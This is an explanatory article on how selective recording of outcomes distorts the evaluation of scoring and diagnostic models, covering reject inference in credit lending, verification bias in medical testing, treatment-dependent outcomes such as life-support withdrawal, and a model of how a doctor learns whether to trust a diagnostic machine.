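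James Heckman's method estimates approval and repayment together and allows the unrecorded influences on them to be correlated. This makes it suitable in principle for a lender that relies on interviews, but the standard version assumes that those influences follow a bell curve. Lenders can also buy credit bureau data on refused applicants, although *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) warns that this is unrealistic for some lenders. Such data help only with applicants who got credit elsewhere, perhaps on different terms, and may show how they handled it.

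When outcomes are missing not at random, a lender usually can't test its assumption with its own records. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) describes this as the most relevant case in practice and notes that the inference then rests entirely on expert judgment. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses German bank data to which its author and colleagues had applied a reject-inference method in 2013. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of the accepted borrowers defaulted. The paper concludes that the data do not determine the quantity the method was supposed to correct for.

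Some checks on rejected applicants use no repayment outcomes. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a scorecard for small businesses in Malaysia that was built from approved applicants and then used to score 264 rejected ones. The scorecard rated 256 of them (97%) high risk and none low risk, which the paper takes as evidence that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. This result shows that the scorecard agreed with the earlier decisions, but nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid. A scorecard that was far too pessimistic about such businesses would have given the same result.

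### Tests against known outcomes

A proper test needs the outcomes of people whom the lender would normally refuse. Kozodoi and colleagues (*European Journal of Operational Research*, 2025) had outcomes for 1,967 small loans in Spain that the lender Monedo had approved at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted in the normal way.

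The researchers trained models with each technique and tested them on the random group. The table gives the default rate among the applicants each model would approve, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%. It also gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, where lower is better.

| Training method | What it assumes | Default rate among approved | Brier score |
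|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | Approved applicants are a good enough guide to the rest | 23.9% | .182 |
| Label all refused as defaulters | None of them would have repaid | 31.4% | .235 |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | A model built on approved applicants classifies refused ones correctly | 24.6% | .183 |
| Parcelling | The analyst knows how much riskier refused applicants are | 24.0% | .180 |
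| Reweighting | Approval depended only on recorded attributes | 23.5% | .184 |
| Heckman, two-step version | The joint model of approval and repayment is right | 23.8% | .183 |
| Bias-aware self-learning | The model can label a carefully chosen part of the refused | 22.1% | .176 |

Most of the established techniques made little difference, and labelling every refused applicant a defaulter made results substantially worse. The researchers' own method, bias-aware self-learning, did best. It discards refused applicants who are very unlike the accepted ones, because a model's guesses about them are unreliable, and those who are nearly the same, because they add little information. Of the rest, it labels only those about whom a simple model is most confident. It still lowered the default rate by less than two points. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025) are also wary of extrapolating to unfamiliar applicants,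 so in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* they label the refused applicants most similar to cases the model already knows. Both methods leave the least familiar applicants unlabelled.

Monedo's approval process was fully automated, which favours methods that assume approval depended on recorded attributes. In simulations where staff overrode more than 20% of decisions using a hidden feature, Heckman's method beat self-learning. A lender whose officers interview every applicant is more like those simulations than like Monedo.

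Kozodoi and colleagues had more success estimating how well an existing model would perform. Their method takes each refused applicant's probability of default from an earlier score and uses it to draw a random outcome. It then measures the model's performance on approved and refused applicants together, and averages the results over many draws. On Monedo's data, checking the model only on approved applicants gave an average error of .031 in the Brier score, and this method reduced it to .007. For the AUC, a measure of ranking ability that is .5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect ranking, the error fell from .123 to .011.

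The result depends on the earlier score, though. If the lender in the first example used its AI's 90% score to draw outcomes for the 400 refused applicants, about 360 would be counted as repaying. Adding the 540 actual repayers gives 900 out of 1,000, so the overconfident score would look calibrated again.

Standard performance measures can also favour the wrong correction. *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* (Scarone, 2026) reports simulations of lenders that retrained their models over ten rounds, using data in which everyone's outcome was known. In one dataset, 22.0% of all applicants defaulted. When a lender trained only on approved applicants, the share of defaulters in its training data fell to 17.1%. When it added refused applicants and labelled them with the model's own predictions, the share rose to 26.8%. Yet labelling refused applicants this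 way gave the highest accuracy of the seven strategies in all six combinations of dataset and model, and training on everyone's true outcomes gave lower accuracy than training on approved applicants alone. The "refused" applicants in these datasets had in fact received credit, since their repayments were recorded, and people whom real lenders turn away may differ even more from those approved. As an alternative, Scarone proposes that lenders approve a small share of the applicants they would otherwise refuse.

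## Flagged patients: unverified negatives and outcomes changed by treatment

A hospital can give the definitive test to some of the patients an AI does not flag, much as Scarone proposes that lenders approve some applicants they would otherwise refuse. A hospital that tests only flagged patients never finds the illnesses the AI misses. If it also tests a few unflagged patients, but an analyst ignores how the hospital chose them, the AI can look far better at finding illness than it is.

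### Testing one unflagged patient in ten

Suppose an AI examines 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. It flags 60 of the ill patients and 90 of the 900 well ones. The hospital tests everyone the AI flagged and a random tenth of the rest.

| | Ill | Well | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, tested | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged, tested | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Not flagged, not tested | 36 | 729 | 765 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

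Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the AI flags, and specificity is the share of well patients it leaves unflagged. The AI's sensitivity is 60% (60 of 100) and its specificity is 90% (810 of 900). An analyst who uses only the 235 tested patients would calculate a sensitivity of 94% (60 of 64) and a specificity of 47% (81 of 171). She would therefore overestimate both how well the AI detects illness and how often it raises false alarms.

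This is verification bias, the error in a test's estimated accuracy that arises because the test's result affects who gets the definitive check. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes showed how to correct it in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (1983). The hospital tested one in ten unflagged patients, so the analyst counts each of them ten times, and the 4 ill patients become 40 and the 81 well ones become 810. Sensitivity is then 60/(60 + 40), or 60%, and specificity is 810/(810 + 90), or 90%. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, which extends the method to several screening tests, describes the same calculation as filling in the untested patients. Of the tested patients without a flag, 4 in 85 were ill, and applying that rate to the 765 untested patients adds 36 ill patients, for the same total of 40.

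Some of the analyst's figures need no correction. She finds that 40% of the flagged patients are ill, and that 4.7% of the unflagged patients are, whether she counts all 850 of them or only the 85 the hospital tested. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that such rates are unbiased when the decision to test depends only on the AI's result. The same is true of calibration. If the AI had scored flagged patients at 40% and the others at 5%, the results from the tested patients would have correctly shown that both scores were about right.

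A clinician who tests only flagged patients finds that 60 are ill and 90 are well, so she can learn that a flag means a 40% chance of illness. But she never sees a miss, so she may conclude that the AI doesn't miss anything and rely on it when she sends unflagged patients home.

### Suspicion and small numbers

Begg and Greenes's correction works here because the hospital picked the 85 patients at random. Suppose the doctor instead chooses them after talking to the patients, and finds 20 of the 40 illnesses the AI missed. An analyst who still multiplies by ten will estimate 200 missed illnesses, although only 100 patients are ill. The corrected sensitivity will then be 60/260, or 23%. The uncorrected figure, 60/80 or 75%, is closer to the true 60%.

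If the patients' records contain the doctor's reasons, the analyst can account for them by doing the calculation separately for each group of patients with similar records. Otherwise, the outcomes are missing not at random, as they are for a lender whose officers rely on interviews.

Even random testing can give a poor estimate when it finds few missed illnesses. The corrected sensitivity of 60% is based on 4 ill patients among the 85. Another random tenth might easily contain 2, which would give 75%, or 6, which would give 50%. The estimate would fall outside the range of 50% to 75% about one time in six.

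Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated screening studies with 5,000 participants, a tenth of whom were ill, and a test with a true AUC of .750. When about 10% of participants got the definitive check, mostly those with high test results, the corrected AUC ranged from .577 to .860 in the middle 95% of simulations. The average was close to the true value, but any single study could have made the test look nearly worthless or very good.

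Cronin and Vickers also found the problem in published research. A study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, based on 435 women. Only 122 of them had the definitive examination, and the swab had missed no disease among those 122. According to Cronin and Vickers, a single missed case would have cut the corrected figure to 70%. A much larger study of heart imaging, with 32 missed cases among 14,273 patients, was more stable. If it had found 25 missed cases, its corrected sensitivity would have been 68% instead of 65%, and with 40 it would have been 62%. The stability of the corrected figure depends on how many missed illnesses the hospital finds, and a good screening test leaves few to find.

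### Five ways of selecting outcomes

A hospital can select outcomes in other ways, and not all of them affect calibration. In 2022, Corbin and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients and a model that gave each patient's exact probability of having a condition. Since the model was perfectly calibrated, any apparent miscalibration had to come from the selection of outcomes. They compared the model's scores with the recorded outcomes under five kinds of selection.

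| Outcomes recorded | What the calibration plot shows | AUC (true value .84) |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | Good calibration | .84 |
| Mainly patients whose outcome is hard to predict | Good calibration, with few patients at very high or low scores | .68 |
| Mainly patients whose outcome is easy to predict | Good calibration, with few patients at middling scores | .91 |
| Everyone without the condition, half of those with it | The model seems to overstate risk | .84 |
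| Everyone with the condition, half of those without it | The model seems to understate risk | .84 |

In the first three cases, selection depended on chance or on features the model had already used, so calibration holds, as it does for loans. In the last two cases, selection depended on the condition itself, which shifts the observed rate in the same way that a loan officer's interviews shift repayment rates. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 80%, and 80 of them have the condition. If the hospital records all 20 without the condition but only 40 of the 80 with it, the observed rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%. If it records all 80 with the condition but only 10 of the others, the observed rate is 80 out of 90, or 89%.

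The fifth case most resembles testing by a doctor with good instincts, who is more likely to test an ill patient than a well one with the same score. If she judges the AI by the patients she tests, she will think it underestimates risk. She would not discover her mistake from the AUC, because it stayed at its true value in Corbin and colleagues' simulation.

Corbin and colleagues then weighted each recorded outcome by one divided by the probability of recording it, which generalizes Begg and Greenes's multiplication by ten. This corrected the calibration plot and the AUC in all five cases, but they had set the probabilities themselves. A hospital that selects on recorded features can estimate them from its own data. In the fourth case, though, it would have to know that it was missing exactly half of the patients with the condition, which it can't learn from the recorded outcomes alone.

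A hospital can also set the probabilities itself. Corbin and colleagues studied models that trigger alerts advising doctors to skip laboratory tests with predictable results. Because doctors may override an alert for unrecorded reasons, they proposed withholding a random share of the alerts. If 5% are withheld, each test result from a patient whose alert was withheld counts 20 times, and results from tests ordered despite an alert are excluded. In simulations with real hospital records, this method recovered the models' true AUC for three laboratory tests, though the estimates became noisier as the share of withheld alerts approached zero.

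### Heart disease in patients nobody tested

Schubert and colleagues had no random sample of untested patients. Doctors had used symptoms, blood tests and whatever else they noticed to choose which emergency patients to catheterize, while the AI had only the ECG. The researchers took three ECG models that others had trained on large collections of recordings and trained them further on the catheterized patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days.

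Among catheterized patients, the models ranked risk fairly well, with AUCs from .740 to .770. Untested patients had no diagnosis, so the researchers used major adverse cardiac events within 30 days instead. For these patients the AUCs were .381, .422 and .478, all below the .5 of random guessing, which means that patients the models rated as higher risk were generally less likely to have an event. The AUCs for death within 30 days were also below .5.

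A model can get the ranking backwards in this way even if it estimates risk perfectly among tested patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG, and 100 of them have a disease that does not show up on it. Doctors test 80 of the 100 because of their symptoms or blood tests, but only 45 of the 900 healthy patients. Of the 125 tested patients with a normal ECG, 64% are ill. Another 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG, and 400 of them are ill. Doctors test 80% of this group, whatever their symptoms, and 40% of those tested are ill. A model trained on the tested patients will learn that a normal ECG means a higher risk than an abnormal one. But among the untested patients, only 2.3% of those with a normal ECG are ill (20 of 875), compared with 40% of those with an abnormal one (80 of 200).

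To see whether this happens with real diagnoses, Schubert and colleagues used a second dataset, from a hospital in Chongqing, China, with 19,955 ECGs from 18,909 patients. All the patients had undergone coronary angiography, which images the heart's arteries. Acute coronary syndrome covers several conditions. Heart attacks caused by a fully blocked artery often leave clear signs on an ECG, but unstable angina, in which blood flow falls without measurable damage to the heart muscle, may leave none. The researchers trained a separate model for each condition, then applied the models to the untested patients at the first hospital.

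The model for blocked arteries had an AUC of .709 for adverse events, and the models for two other types of heart attack had AUCs of .693 and .680. The model for unstable angina had an AUC of .310. Among untested patients, 34.3% of the tenth with the lowest scores from this model had an adverse event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores. A model trained on all the conditions together had an AUC of .517, close to chance.

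The unstable angina result may have another cause besides the selection of patients for testing. In the Chongqing data, the patients without unstable angina included people with heart attacks. The model could therefore have learned to give low scores to the ECGs of heart attack patients, who are at high risk of further events. It also did worse than chance on adverse events among catheterized patients, with an AUC of .402. The heart attack cases do not explain why the three models trained at the first hospital failed on untested patients, since those models never had to distinguish unstable angina from a heart attack.

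Schubert and colleagues tested the selection explanation in a simulation where they knew every outcome. The ranking reversed only when doctors tested selectively and some of the disease was invisible to the model. Weighting patients by their chance of being tested, estimated from the model's own input, left the AUC among untested patients at .378. Weighting by the true chance, which also depended on the doctors' extra information, raised it to .638. Training the model only on the kind of disease it could detect also raised it. Weighting by the true chance requires knowing the doctors' reasons for testing, and training only on detectable disease requires records that distinguish one kind of disease from another.

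Neither remedy can show which of the untested emergency patients had acute coronary syndrome, so nobody can calculate the models' sensitivity or calibration for these patients. The adverse events are still good evidence that using the models to decide who can go home would be dangerous. A clinician who followed only the catheterized patients would miss this evidence. She would find that higher scores usually went with more disease, and could reasonably expect the same of the patients she hadn't tested.

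### A correct alarm that looks false

Many other medical scores predict something that has not happened yet, and doctors use them to prevent it. A flagged patient's outcome then depends on the treatment as well as the risk.

Suppose an AI estimates that each of 100 patients has a 60% risk of a heart attack in the next month, and 60 of them would have one without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, the treatment prevents half of the heart attacks, and 30 patients have one. A clinician following these patients sees 70 flagged patients who don't have a heart attack. Forty of them wouldn't have had one even without treatment, and treatment prevented one in the other 30, but she can't tell which patients are which. She will probably conclude that the AI's estimates are twice the true risk. If she starts to ignore its alarms, some patients will have heart attacks that treatment would have prevented.

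She could also make the opposite mistake. If the true risk was only 30% and the treatment did nothing, 30 of the 100 would again have a heart attack. If she believed the treatment worked, she could credit it with preventing 30 heart attacks and go on trusting an AI that overstates risk by a factor of two. Her records would be the same in both situations, even with the outcome of every flagged patient, because they don't show what would have happened to each patient without treatment.

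The score therefore needs a definition of calibration that refers to the untreated outcome. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, write Y⁰ for the outcome a patient would have under a reference condition, such as no treatment. They call a model counterfactually well calibrated if, in every subgroup of patients, the average score equals the average of Y⁰. For patients with a given score, the corresponding condition is

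E[Y⁰ | p(x) = v] = v.

This condition means that, of all patients with score v, a share v would have the outcome if nobody treated them. The AI in the first situation meets this condition at 60%, although only 30% of its flagged patients had a heart attack. If the hospital lowered the score to 30% to match its records, the new score would correctly predict what happens to patients who get the treatment, but it would be wrong as a guide to who needs treatment. A doctor who treated only patients scoring above 50% would leave all 100 untreated.

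To estimate Y⁰ for treated patients, Neher and Wolfson combine a model that predicts outcomes, fitted to the records of untreated patients, with a model that predicts who gets treatment. Statisticians call this doubly robust because the estimate is sound in large samples if either model is right. The method still requires some untreated patients who resemble the treated ones, and records that contain whatever influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If a hospital treats everyone with a score above 50%, any estimate for those patients is extrapolated from patients with lower scores. If doctors leave a high-scoring patient untreated because she looks well, and her records don't mention this, her outcome is a poor guide to how the treated patients would have done without treatment.

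### A wrong forecast that comes true

Treatment decisions can also make a forecast look better than it is. Suppose an AI gives each of 100 comatose patients a 5% chance of recovery, when 20 of them would recover with continued life support. Doctors continue life support for 10 patients, chosen at random, and withdraw it from the other 90. Two of the 10 recover, and the other 98 patients die. The recorded recovery rate is 2%, so the forecast looks slightly too optimistic, when it was far too pessimistic. Clinicians would see most patients die, as the AI had predicted, and each death would seem to justify withdrawing life support from the next patient.

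Such a forecast has to be judged by what would happen if care continued. A score of 5% is then calibrated if 5% of the patients given that score would recover with continued life support. Once life support is withdrawn, nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered.

Doctors' own forecasts have the same effect. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients admitted to one medical center between 2010 and 2022 who were comatose after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 620 woke and left hospital, and 340 were discharged unresponsive or declared brain-dead. The other 1,431 had uncertain outcomes. In 867 of those cases, doctors had withdrawn life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the study counted them as uncertain too because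 doctors might have treated them less aggressively. Half of the withdrawals came within 76 hours of the arrest, but a quarter of the patients who recovered took longer than 91 hours to wake.

The researchers asked 38 international experts what would have happened to the 1,431 patients. Groups of three or four met by video and reviewed each patient's history, brain scans and recordings of brain activity. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued, on a seven-step scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not".

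For 518 patients (36.2%), all the experts put the chance below 1%. For the other 913 (63.8%), at least one expert put it at 1% or more, but in 686 of these cases the experts disagreed about whether it reached 1%. At least one expert put the chance at 10% or more for only 203 patients. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and they may have learned to be pessimistic on wards where doctors withdraw life support early. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than the others.

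Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used these estimates to examine AI forecasts. They studied 2,497 patients from the same registry, 1,068 with known outcomes (726 recovered) and 1,429 with uncertain ones. They converted each step of the experts' scale into a probability, normally the top of its range, and averaged the experts' answers for each patient. They then trained neural networks on nine facts about each patient, such as age, initial heart rhythm and response to pain, and varied how much the training relied on the experts. Training that relied more on the experts also gave more weight to patients known to have done badly.

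| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, uncertain outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | .882 | .116 | 41 points |
| Moderate use of experts' estimates | .883 | .230 | 12 points |
| Heavy use of experts' estimates | .884 | .407 | 5 points |

The three networks are equally good by AUC, but for the patients with uncertain outcomes, the first network's probabilities differed from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points, mostly because they were much higher. It was trained on a group in which 68% recovered, and doctors probably continue life support more often for patients with better prospects. In a different type of model, weighting the patients with known outcomes to resemble the others reduced the gap only from 41 points to 39.

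The third network agreed closely with the experts, but it gave almost everyone a low chance of recovery, including patients who did recover. Its Brier score of .407 is worse than the .250 a forecaster would get by giving every patient a 50% chance. Shen and colleagues present this as a trade-off for each hospital to settle, and they do not treat the experts' estimates as the truth.

Agreement with the experts is also a weak test of whether a model has learned anything from them. One type of model came within 14 points of the experts on average when Shen and colleagues labelled all 1,429 uncertain patients as non-recoveries, and within 16 when they trained it on the experts' own estimates. Because most of the estimates were close to zero, a model can do well on this measure if it is trained as though no patient whose life support was withdrawn could have recovered.

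Better evidence would have to come from patients who kept receiving full treatment despite a poor forecast. Some researchers have looked for such patients in places where law or custom rules out withdrawing life support. Elmer and colleagues point out that even there, doctors who expect a patient to die may treat that patient less intensively.

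## A doctor supervising a diagnostic machine: when belief fails to reach the truth

A doctor's trust in an AI affects which patients she tests, and the test results affect her trust. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan, two professors of management science at ESMT Berlin, prove that this loop can lead a doctor to doubt a better machine forever, or to trust a worse one, even if she makes the best decision she can for every patient. The article appeared online in 2023 and in print in *Management Science* in January 2026.

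### The doctor, the machine and the biopsy

The doctor sees a long series of patients and decides for each one whether to perform a biopsy. She and the machine each give a yes-or-no judgment of whether the patient is ill. The machine is either better at this than she is or worse, and she doesn't know which. Her belief, b, is the probability she assigns to the machine being better. After a biopsy she knows whether the machine was right, and she updates b by Bayes' rule. If she doesn't perform a biopsy, b doesn't change.

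The doctor knows the prevalence, p, which is the base rate of the disease. She also knows her own sensitivity (the share of ill patients she diagnoses correctly) and specificity (the share of well patients she diagnoses correctly), and what each would be for a better and a worse machine. In the example that follows, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 for the better machine, 0.8 for the doctor and 0.7 for the worse machine.

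The action threshold, r, is the probability of illness at which she performs a biopsy. It depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing an illness is one and a half times as bad as a needless biopsy, r is 40%.

### Whose reading prevails

When the doctor and the machine agree, she does what both readings suggest. When they disagree, her decision depends on b. The table shows the probability that the patient is ill when prevalence is 30%. It uses the model's assumption that, among ill patients and well patients separately, the machine is no more likely to err when the doctor errs than when she is right.

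| Disagreement | If she were sure the machine is worse | If b is 50% | If she were sure the machine is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor positive, machine negative | 42% | 30% | 16% |
| Doctor negative, machine positive | 20% | 30% | 49% |

With r at 40%, a doctor who is sure the machine is worse follows her own reading in both rows, and one who is sure it is better follows the machine. For a doctor who is 50% confident that the machine is better, the probability is 30% whichever way the readings disagree, so she performs a biopsy only if both are positive.

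Her behaviour changes at beliefs of 10% and 81%, where one of these probabilities is exactly 40%. She follows her own reading if her belief is at most 10%, follows the machine's if it is at least 81%, and in between acts only if both readings are positive. If prevalence is 70% and r is 60%, the cutoffs are again 10% and 81%, but in between she acts if either reading is positive.

### Belief as a random walk

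Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds, b/(1 − b). After each biopsy shows whether the machine's reading was correct, the doctor multiplies the odds that the machine is better by the probability of that result from a better machine divided by its probability from a worse one. In the example, this ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, for a correct reading and 0.1/0.3, or one third, for a wrong one. On a logarithmic scale, she adds 0.25 for a correct reading and subtracts 1.10 for a wrong one, so one wrong reading cancels a little over four correct ones.

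The log-odds therefore follow a random walk, rising or falling by chance with each biopsy. The walk's drift is the average change per patient. If the drift were always positive, the log-odds would eventually rise without limit and b would approach 1; if it were always negative, b would approach 0. But b determines which patients the doctor tests, so when b crosses a cutoff, the mix of correct and wrong readings she sees changes, and so does the drift.

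Suppose first that she always acts on her own reading and only watches the machine. Of 1,000 patients at 30% prevalence, she performs biopsies on 380, and a better machine reads 342 of them correctly and 38 incorrectly. Her log-odds that the machine is the better one rise by about 44. With a worse machine, which reads 266 correctly and 114 incorrectly, they fall by about 58. She learns the truth in both cases, and de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this holds at any prevalence. Her choice of patients does not depend on the machine, so among those she tests, she sees both its positive and its negative readings.

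Now suppose that she always follows the machine and biopsies only the patients it flags. If the machine is the better one, then at 30% prevalence it flags 270 ill patients and 70 well ones. The 270 correct alarms add about 68 to her log-odds and the 70 false alarms subtract about 77, so her belief in the better machine drifts towards zero.

The cause is the number of alarms. At this prevalence a better machine flags 34% of patients and a worse one 42%, because most patients are well and the worse machine raises more false alarms. So an alarm is slight evidence that the machine is worse, and a negative reading is slight evidence that it is better. When the doctor compares 0.9 with 0.7, or 0.1 with 0.3, she counts the evidence from the alarm as well as from the biopsy, but she never counts the negative readings that would balance it. At 70% prevalence the error is in the opposite direction,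 because a better machine then flags 66% of patients and a worse one 58%, which makes each alarm slight evidence that the machine is better.

To find the prevalence at which the drift changes sign, write α₁ and β₁ for the sensitivity and specificity of a better machine, α₀ and β₀ for those of a worse one, and α and β for those of the machine she actually has. The drift is zero when

p·α·log(α₁/α₀) + (1 − p)·(1 − β)·log((1 − β₁)/(1 − β₀)) = 0.

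The left-hand term is the gain per patient from correct alarms, and the right-hand term is the loss from false alarms. For the better machine, the equation becomes 0.226p = 0.110(1 − p), which gives a threshold of about 0.33. For the worse machine, it becomes 0.176p = 0.330(1 − p), which gives about 0.65. Whichever machine she has, a doctor who always follows it will conclude that it is the worse one if prevalence is below 33% and the better one if prevalence is above 65%. She reliably learns the truth only when prevalence is between these values.

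These thresholds also matter to a doctor who may overrule the machine, because she follows it whenever her belief in its reliability is high enough. When her belief is low enough, she acts on her own reading, and her belief then drifts towards the truth. The table shows the results.

| Prevalence in the example | Machine is better | Machine is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | She never settles | She learns the truth |
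| 33% to 65% | She learns the truth | She learns the truth |
| Above 65% | She learns the truth | She either learns the truth or ends up certain that the machine is better |

### A better machine that she keeps overruling

Suppose the machine is better, prevalence is 30%, the action threshold is 40%, and the doctor's belief starts at 50%. At first, she performs a biopsy only when both readings are positive. If the first six biopsies all find disease, her belief rises to 82%, and she then follows the machine even against her own judgment. A false alarm on the next patient would lower her belief to 60%, and she would start overruling the machine again.

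In the long run, what matters is how the machine performs on each side of the cutoff.

| Per 1,000 patients, better machine | Correct alarms she sees | False alarms she sees | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| She needs both readings | 216 | 14 | +39 |
| She follows the machine | 270 | 70 | −9 |

While she performs a biopsy only when both readings call for one, her own reading screens out 56 of the machine's 70 false alarms. The machine therefore looks excellent, and she trusts it more. Once she trusts it enough to stop screening, she sees all 70 false alarms and her trust slowly falls. If her belief falls below 10%, she returns to acting on her own reading, and the results raise it again. Her belief keeps crossing the 81% cutoff forever.

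The downward drift is so weak here that she can spend long periods almost certain that the machine is better. From a belief of 99%, she takes roughly 400 patients on average to fall back to the cutoff. The gains and losses have to balance over time, so she follows the machine for a little over four-fifths of all patients. For most of the rest, she sends home anyone about whom the two readings disagree, so she misses 84 illnesses per 1,000 patients instead of 30 but performs 14 needless biopsies instead of 70. If a missed illness counts as one and a half needless biopsies, the total harm is 140 instead of 115. Because she works this way less than a fifth of the time, her hesitation raises the total harm by only a few per cent overall.

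An observer would see a doctor who regularly overrules a machine that is better than she is. Psychologists call the tendency to reject such machines algorithm aversion and often attribute it to distrust. But this doctor started with an even opinion, and the result would have been the same if she had started at 95%. In *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), ESMT Berlin's press release about the research, de Véricourt similarly explains that people may override machines because they are "simply not learning how to effectively use machines correctly". The theorems show that this can happen, but observers can't tell from the overruling alone whether a particular doctor is distrustful or has learned from a misleading sample.

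According to Knowable Magazine, most diseases are relatively uncommon, so any diagnostic tool will raise many false alarms that doctors have to recognize and overrule. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, these false alarms also keep a doctor from settling on the belief that the tool is better than she is.

### A worse machine that wins her trust

Now suppose the machine is worse, prevalence is 70% and the action threshold is 60%. This threshold suits a risky procedure better than a biopsy, because it implies that acting needlessly is 1.5 times as bad as missing an illness. The doctor again starts at 50%, but she now acts if either reading is positive.

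At first, this protects her from the machine's mistakes. Per 1,000 patients, she correctly identifies and treats 168 ill patients whom the machine missed. These misses and 90 false alarms outweigh the machine's correct readings, so her log-odds fall by about 150. Her belief will usually drop below 10% within a few dozen patients. Below that level, she acts on her own reading, and the log-odds keep falling by about 95 per 1,000 patients.

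But the machine may have a lucky start. Six correct readings in a row would take her past 81%, and she would stop acting on her own suspicions. From then on she sees outcomes only for the patients the machine flags. Per 1,000 patients, the machine raises 490 correct alarms and 90 false ones, which increases her log-odds by about 24. It also misses 210 ill patients, but she no longer tests any of them.

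A run of false alarms can still bring her back below the cutoff. The higher her belief climbs, the longer the run must be, and there is a positive chance that it never comes. In that case her belief approaches 1 and she follows the worse machine forever. By a rough calculation, this happens to about one in 20 doctors who start at 50%. The others learn the truth. A doctor who starts with more trust, perhaps because of the maker's claims, is more likely to end up wrong, since she needs less luck to cross the cutoff or is above it already.

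This mistake does much more harm than the hesitation over the better machine. Per 1,000 patients, following the worse machine instead of her own reading raises missed illnesses from 140 to 210 and needless procedures from 60 to 90, a 50% increase in each.

### If she mistrusts the machine

de Véricourt and Gurkan also study a doctor who is biased against the machine. One way to be biased is to give her own reading extra weight when she decides. She averages two probabilities of illness, one from her own reading and one from the machine's, and puts a weight λ on her own. As long as λ lies in a middle range, where she would still follow a machine she knew to be better, this changes only the beliefs at which she switches from one rule to another. The learning failures occur at exactly the same prevalences as before.

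Mistrust matters more if it affects what she learns. Suppose she counts each of the machine's errors as μ errors, with μ above 1. In the example with the worse machine and 70% prevalence, a μ of about 1.25 is enough to turn the upward drift at high belief into a downward one, and she then always finds out that the machine is worse. If the machine is better, any μ up to about 2.06 does no harm at this prevalence.

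When her mistrust is above 2.06, the doctor can draw the wrong conclusion about a better machine even while she acts on her own reading. At 30% prevalence, where an unbiased doctor never settles, a doctor this mistrustful eventually rejects the better machine for good. At 70%, chance determines whether she rejects or accepts it. Some mistrust can therefore improve her learning, but to choose the right amount she would have to know whether the machine is better.

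### When the machine is neither better nor worse

Many machines are better than a doctor at some things and worse at others. In another extension, the doctor must learn which of two machines she has. One raises alarms often, with high sensitivity and low specificity, so she should act on its alarms only if she agrees with them. The other raises fewer alarms, both true and false, so she should act if either her own reading or the machine's is positive.

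The doctor always learns that the machine is the alarm-prone one if it is, but she may never learn that it is the quieter one. Once she is confident enough that it is alarm-prone, she acts only when both readings are positive, so every outcome she sees follows an alarm. Any alarm, correct or false, is more likely to come from the alarm-prone machine, so she can only become more confident that she has that one. If she has the quieter machine, she always ends up with the wrong belief when prevalence is below a certain level, and may or may not when it is above that level.

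### What the untested patients could have taught her

In all of these cases, the doctor learns nothing from patients she doesn't biopsy. She doesn't see their outcomes, but she does see whether the machine flagged them, and she knows how often each kind of machine raises alarms. She could therefore count the alarms, without doing any biopsies, to help judge which kind she has. At 30% prevalence, a machine that flags 340 of 1,000 patients is behaving like the better one, and a machine that flags 420 is behaving like the worse one.

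De Véricourt and Gurkan treat this possibility in their online appendix, where the doctor revises her belief after every untested patient, using the machine's reading and her own. In the example, suppose she is following a machine and it gives a negative reading. If her own reading is also negative, she multiplies the odds that the machine is better by 1.24, because both readings are negative for 51% of patients when it is better and 41% when it is worse. If her own reading is positive, she multiplies the odds by 0.88, because that combination occurs for 15% and 17% of patients respectively. A doctor who does this always learns the truth, at any prevalence, even though she sees no more outcomes than before.

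She doesn't have to do it perfectly. The appendix also lets her give this evidence only a fraction of its proper weight. At 30% prevalence, a doctor with a better machine will learn the truth if the fraction is above about 10%. At 70% prevalence, a doctor with a worse machine needs about 21%. (The appendix's formula for the worse machine seems to contain a slip, and this figure uses the worse machine's own probabilities where the formula has the better one's.)

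The failures in this model therefore come from ignoring the untested patients, and the missing outcomes alone would not cause them. In the working paper, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2022) wrote that the doctor observes whether the machine is correct only if she acts, which is a limit on her information. In the published abstract of *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, they later described this as a "verification bias" to which she is subject, using the term for her way of learning instead of for an error in a test's estimated accuracy.

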